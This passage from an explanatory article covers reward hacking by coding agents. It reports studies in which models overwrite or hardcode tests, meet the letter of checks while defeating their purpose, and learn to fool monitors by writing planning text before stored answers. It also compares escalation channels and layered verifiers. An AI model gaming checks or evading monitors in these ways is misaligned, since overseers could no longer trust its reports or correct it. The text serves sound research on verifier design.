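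Running the program is a better check than measuring its text. *Multi-step SWE* includes tasks in which an agent upgrades a program to a new version of the web framework Rails. The verifier starts the program and reads the Rails version from the running program, because an agent could change the version number in a configuration file without doing the upgrade.

### Edits that meet the letter of a requirement

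Bhardwaj and colleagues also had agents look for gaps in checks. Most of the 69 tasks in their collection produce documents, data or configuration instead of code. Each task counts as finished when it passes an automatic check that the working agent can't edit.

For 10 of the tasks, the researchers showed five agents the stated purpose and a finished result, but not the check, and asked them to write edits that met the letter of the requirement but defeated its purpose. The agents' 38 edits exposed 16 defects in the checks. Four of these were in a check that every code file had a test. The researchers' mechanical edits couldn't test that requirement because it concerns two files at once, and they changed only one file at a time.

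The paper doesn't report the checks' miss rate before the researchers repaired them. After the repairs, the checks missed none of the 38 edits, but with so few edits, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.2%, the upper end of the 95% interval. It could be higher for new edits, because the researchers used these same 38 to guide the repairs. The researchers asked for harmful edits, so the experiment shows what checks can miss, but not how often agents would exploit those gaps on their own.

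### Why auditing preserves a check's value

Developers can use a check to compute rewards or only to audit the trained model. A check used only for auditing stays informative for longer because training doesn't select answers that evade it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives 100 hollow answers and a check can recognise 80 of them. Each of five rounds of training against the check halves the number of recognisable answers, leaving 2.5 of the 80, while the other 20 stay unchanged. The total falls from 100 to 22.5, but the check now catches only 11% of the hollow answers instead of 80%. Its alarms have fallen by 97%, which overstates the 78% fall in hollow answers.

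In practice the loss can be larger, because a model can also learn new ways to evade a check. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained a small model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. A larger model judged the answers, and training penalised those it flagged. In the runs the researchers compared, this judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges never used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second judge for auditing therefore helped little if it had the same weaknesses as the first.

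Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a good monitor score can be misleading. They trained a model on short Python problems, each with one visible test that the model could pass by storing the expected answer. Two monitors penalised the model for settling on its final code early in its reasoning, as it might if the answer were stored. After training, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs, and only held-out tests showed which runs had gone wrong. The share of answers that passed the visible test but failed a held-out one was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the others. The model had often learned to write generic planning text first and then give the same stored answer.

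A check can still work after being used in training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared two ways of training with monitors that read a model's internal activity. When the monitor's score only adjusted the reward, two monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacked answers after training. When the score was part of the quantity that training directly minimises, the monitors flagged none of them. Mutation testing and the other program checks can normally be used only in the first way, because training can't calculate how a small change in the model would alter their results.

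### What to hold back

Developers can use some mutants, mutation operators and tests to reward the model and keep others for auditing. Hidden mutants made by the same operators can show whether the model has tailored its tests to particular mutants. Holding back whole operators is more informative, because mutants from the same operators can't show whether the tests miss faults that those operators never imitate.

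Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checks missed none of the 171 original mechanical edits, which had guided the repairs. The researchers then tested the same checks on new kinds of edit, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. The original edits had destroyed the whole file. The checks missed 14 of the 60 new edits, or 23% (95% interval 14% to 35%). In three cases, the researchers had fixed a flaw in one check but not in similar ones.

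The agent must not have access to the hidden tests, since even hardened verifiers usually failed against an attacker that could read them. Developers also need a new set of hidden tests once they have used the old one to guide repairs or choose between models, because its results are no longer independent.

### Giving the agent a way to report a faulty test

An agent may cheat because a faulty test rejects correct work. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents would report such a fault if they had a tool for doing so. Eight models attempted nine programming-contest problems with known faults in their tests or checkers. Gomez varied whether the agent had the reporting tool and whether it had a written policy against editing tests and hardcoding answers. Each of the four combinations had 360 runs:

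| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the full policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the share of problems solved stayed about the same (52.5%, up from 50.6% with neither). A single sentence in the instructions, without the tool or the full policy, reduced cheating only to 16.9%.

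Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real fault. In the runs with the tool, monitoring the agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the fault 38% of the time. Adding the reports raised this to 48%.

The results may not carry over to ordinary projects. All nine problems came from one benchmark, and without the tool or policy, the cheating rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across problems. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated in a first test. The instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from that advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the tool alone or the policy alone than with neither.

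The experiment didn't train any models. Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Such a reward would need its own check, because a model could learn to report faults that don't exist.

### The case for several imperfect checks

These gaps might matter less if a model had to pass several checks at once. Each check may be easy to satisfy alone, but passing a stub scan, a body-removal check and hidden tests while responding correctly to every input may be harder with fake code than with real code. Training would then favour real work even if no check were perfect.

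Whether this holds depends on the chance of passing. Suppose there are five checks, each of which misses 30% of fake answers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. The numbers are invented, and an honest attempt that fails earns nothing:

| Approach | Chance of earning the reward |
|---|---|
| Fake answer, if the checks' errors are independent | 0.3⁵ = 0.2% |
| Fake answer, if all five checks miss the same 10% of fakes | About 10% |
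| Honest attempt, if the model solves 10% of such tasks | 0.1 × 0.95⁵ = 8% |
| Honest attempt, if the model solves half of such tasks | 0.5 × 0.95⁵ = 39% |

Even a weak model does better by doing the work if the checks make independent errors, but if they share a blind spot, faking it is the better strategy until the model becomes good enough at the task. A model that learns to target the blind spot would pass far more than 10% of the time.

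Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring work to pass an additional check, however poor, never increases the share of bad work accepted, though it may increase the share of good work rejected. Their proof covers a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't limit what a model might learn during training.

In some experiments, random errors in the checks did little harm. In the study of programming problems with overwritable tests, simulated monitors that erred at random but were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for attempting the problem. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a similar tolerance for random errors. The best average test reward was 0.892 when the verifier wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected 5% of answers, and 0.869 when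 both rates were 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Making honest work easier helps too. Without a monitor, all runs on hard programming problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model could earn reward by making a claim that nobody checked or by producing evidence that a program could verify. Models that were better at producing the evidence bluffed less.

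The main objection is that real checks don't err at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger can make it stop improving or collapse. In one experiment it describes, a verifier for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a similar trick that worked only half the time. A second check may therefore stop a model from learning a trick if it catches the trick often enough, even if it misses some cases.

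As in code review, though, a second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Hidden tests and checks on the size of an effect complement checks that rely on the project's own tests, because they are based on the specification.

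Choosing checks that err towards rejecting answers may also help. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared four faulty verifiers on decisions governed by written rules. As the size of the verifier's error increased, the damage from training rose 2.3 times as steeply when the verifier was too lenient as when it was too strict. However, each correct answer that a strict check rejects makes honest work less rewarding. No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent against stub scans, parameter checks, mutation testing and hidden tests together, so it is not yet known whether the combination would make real work the easiest way to pass.
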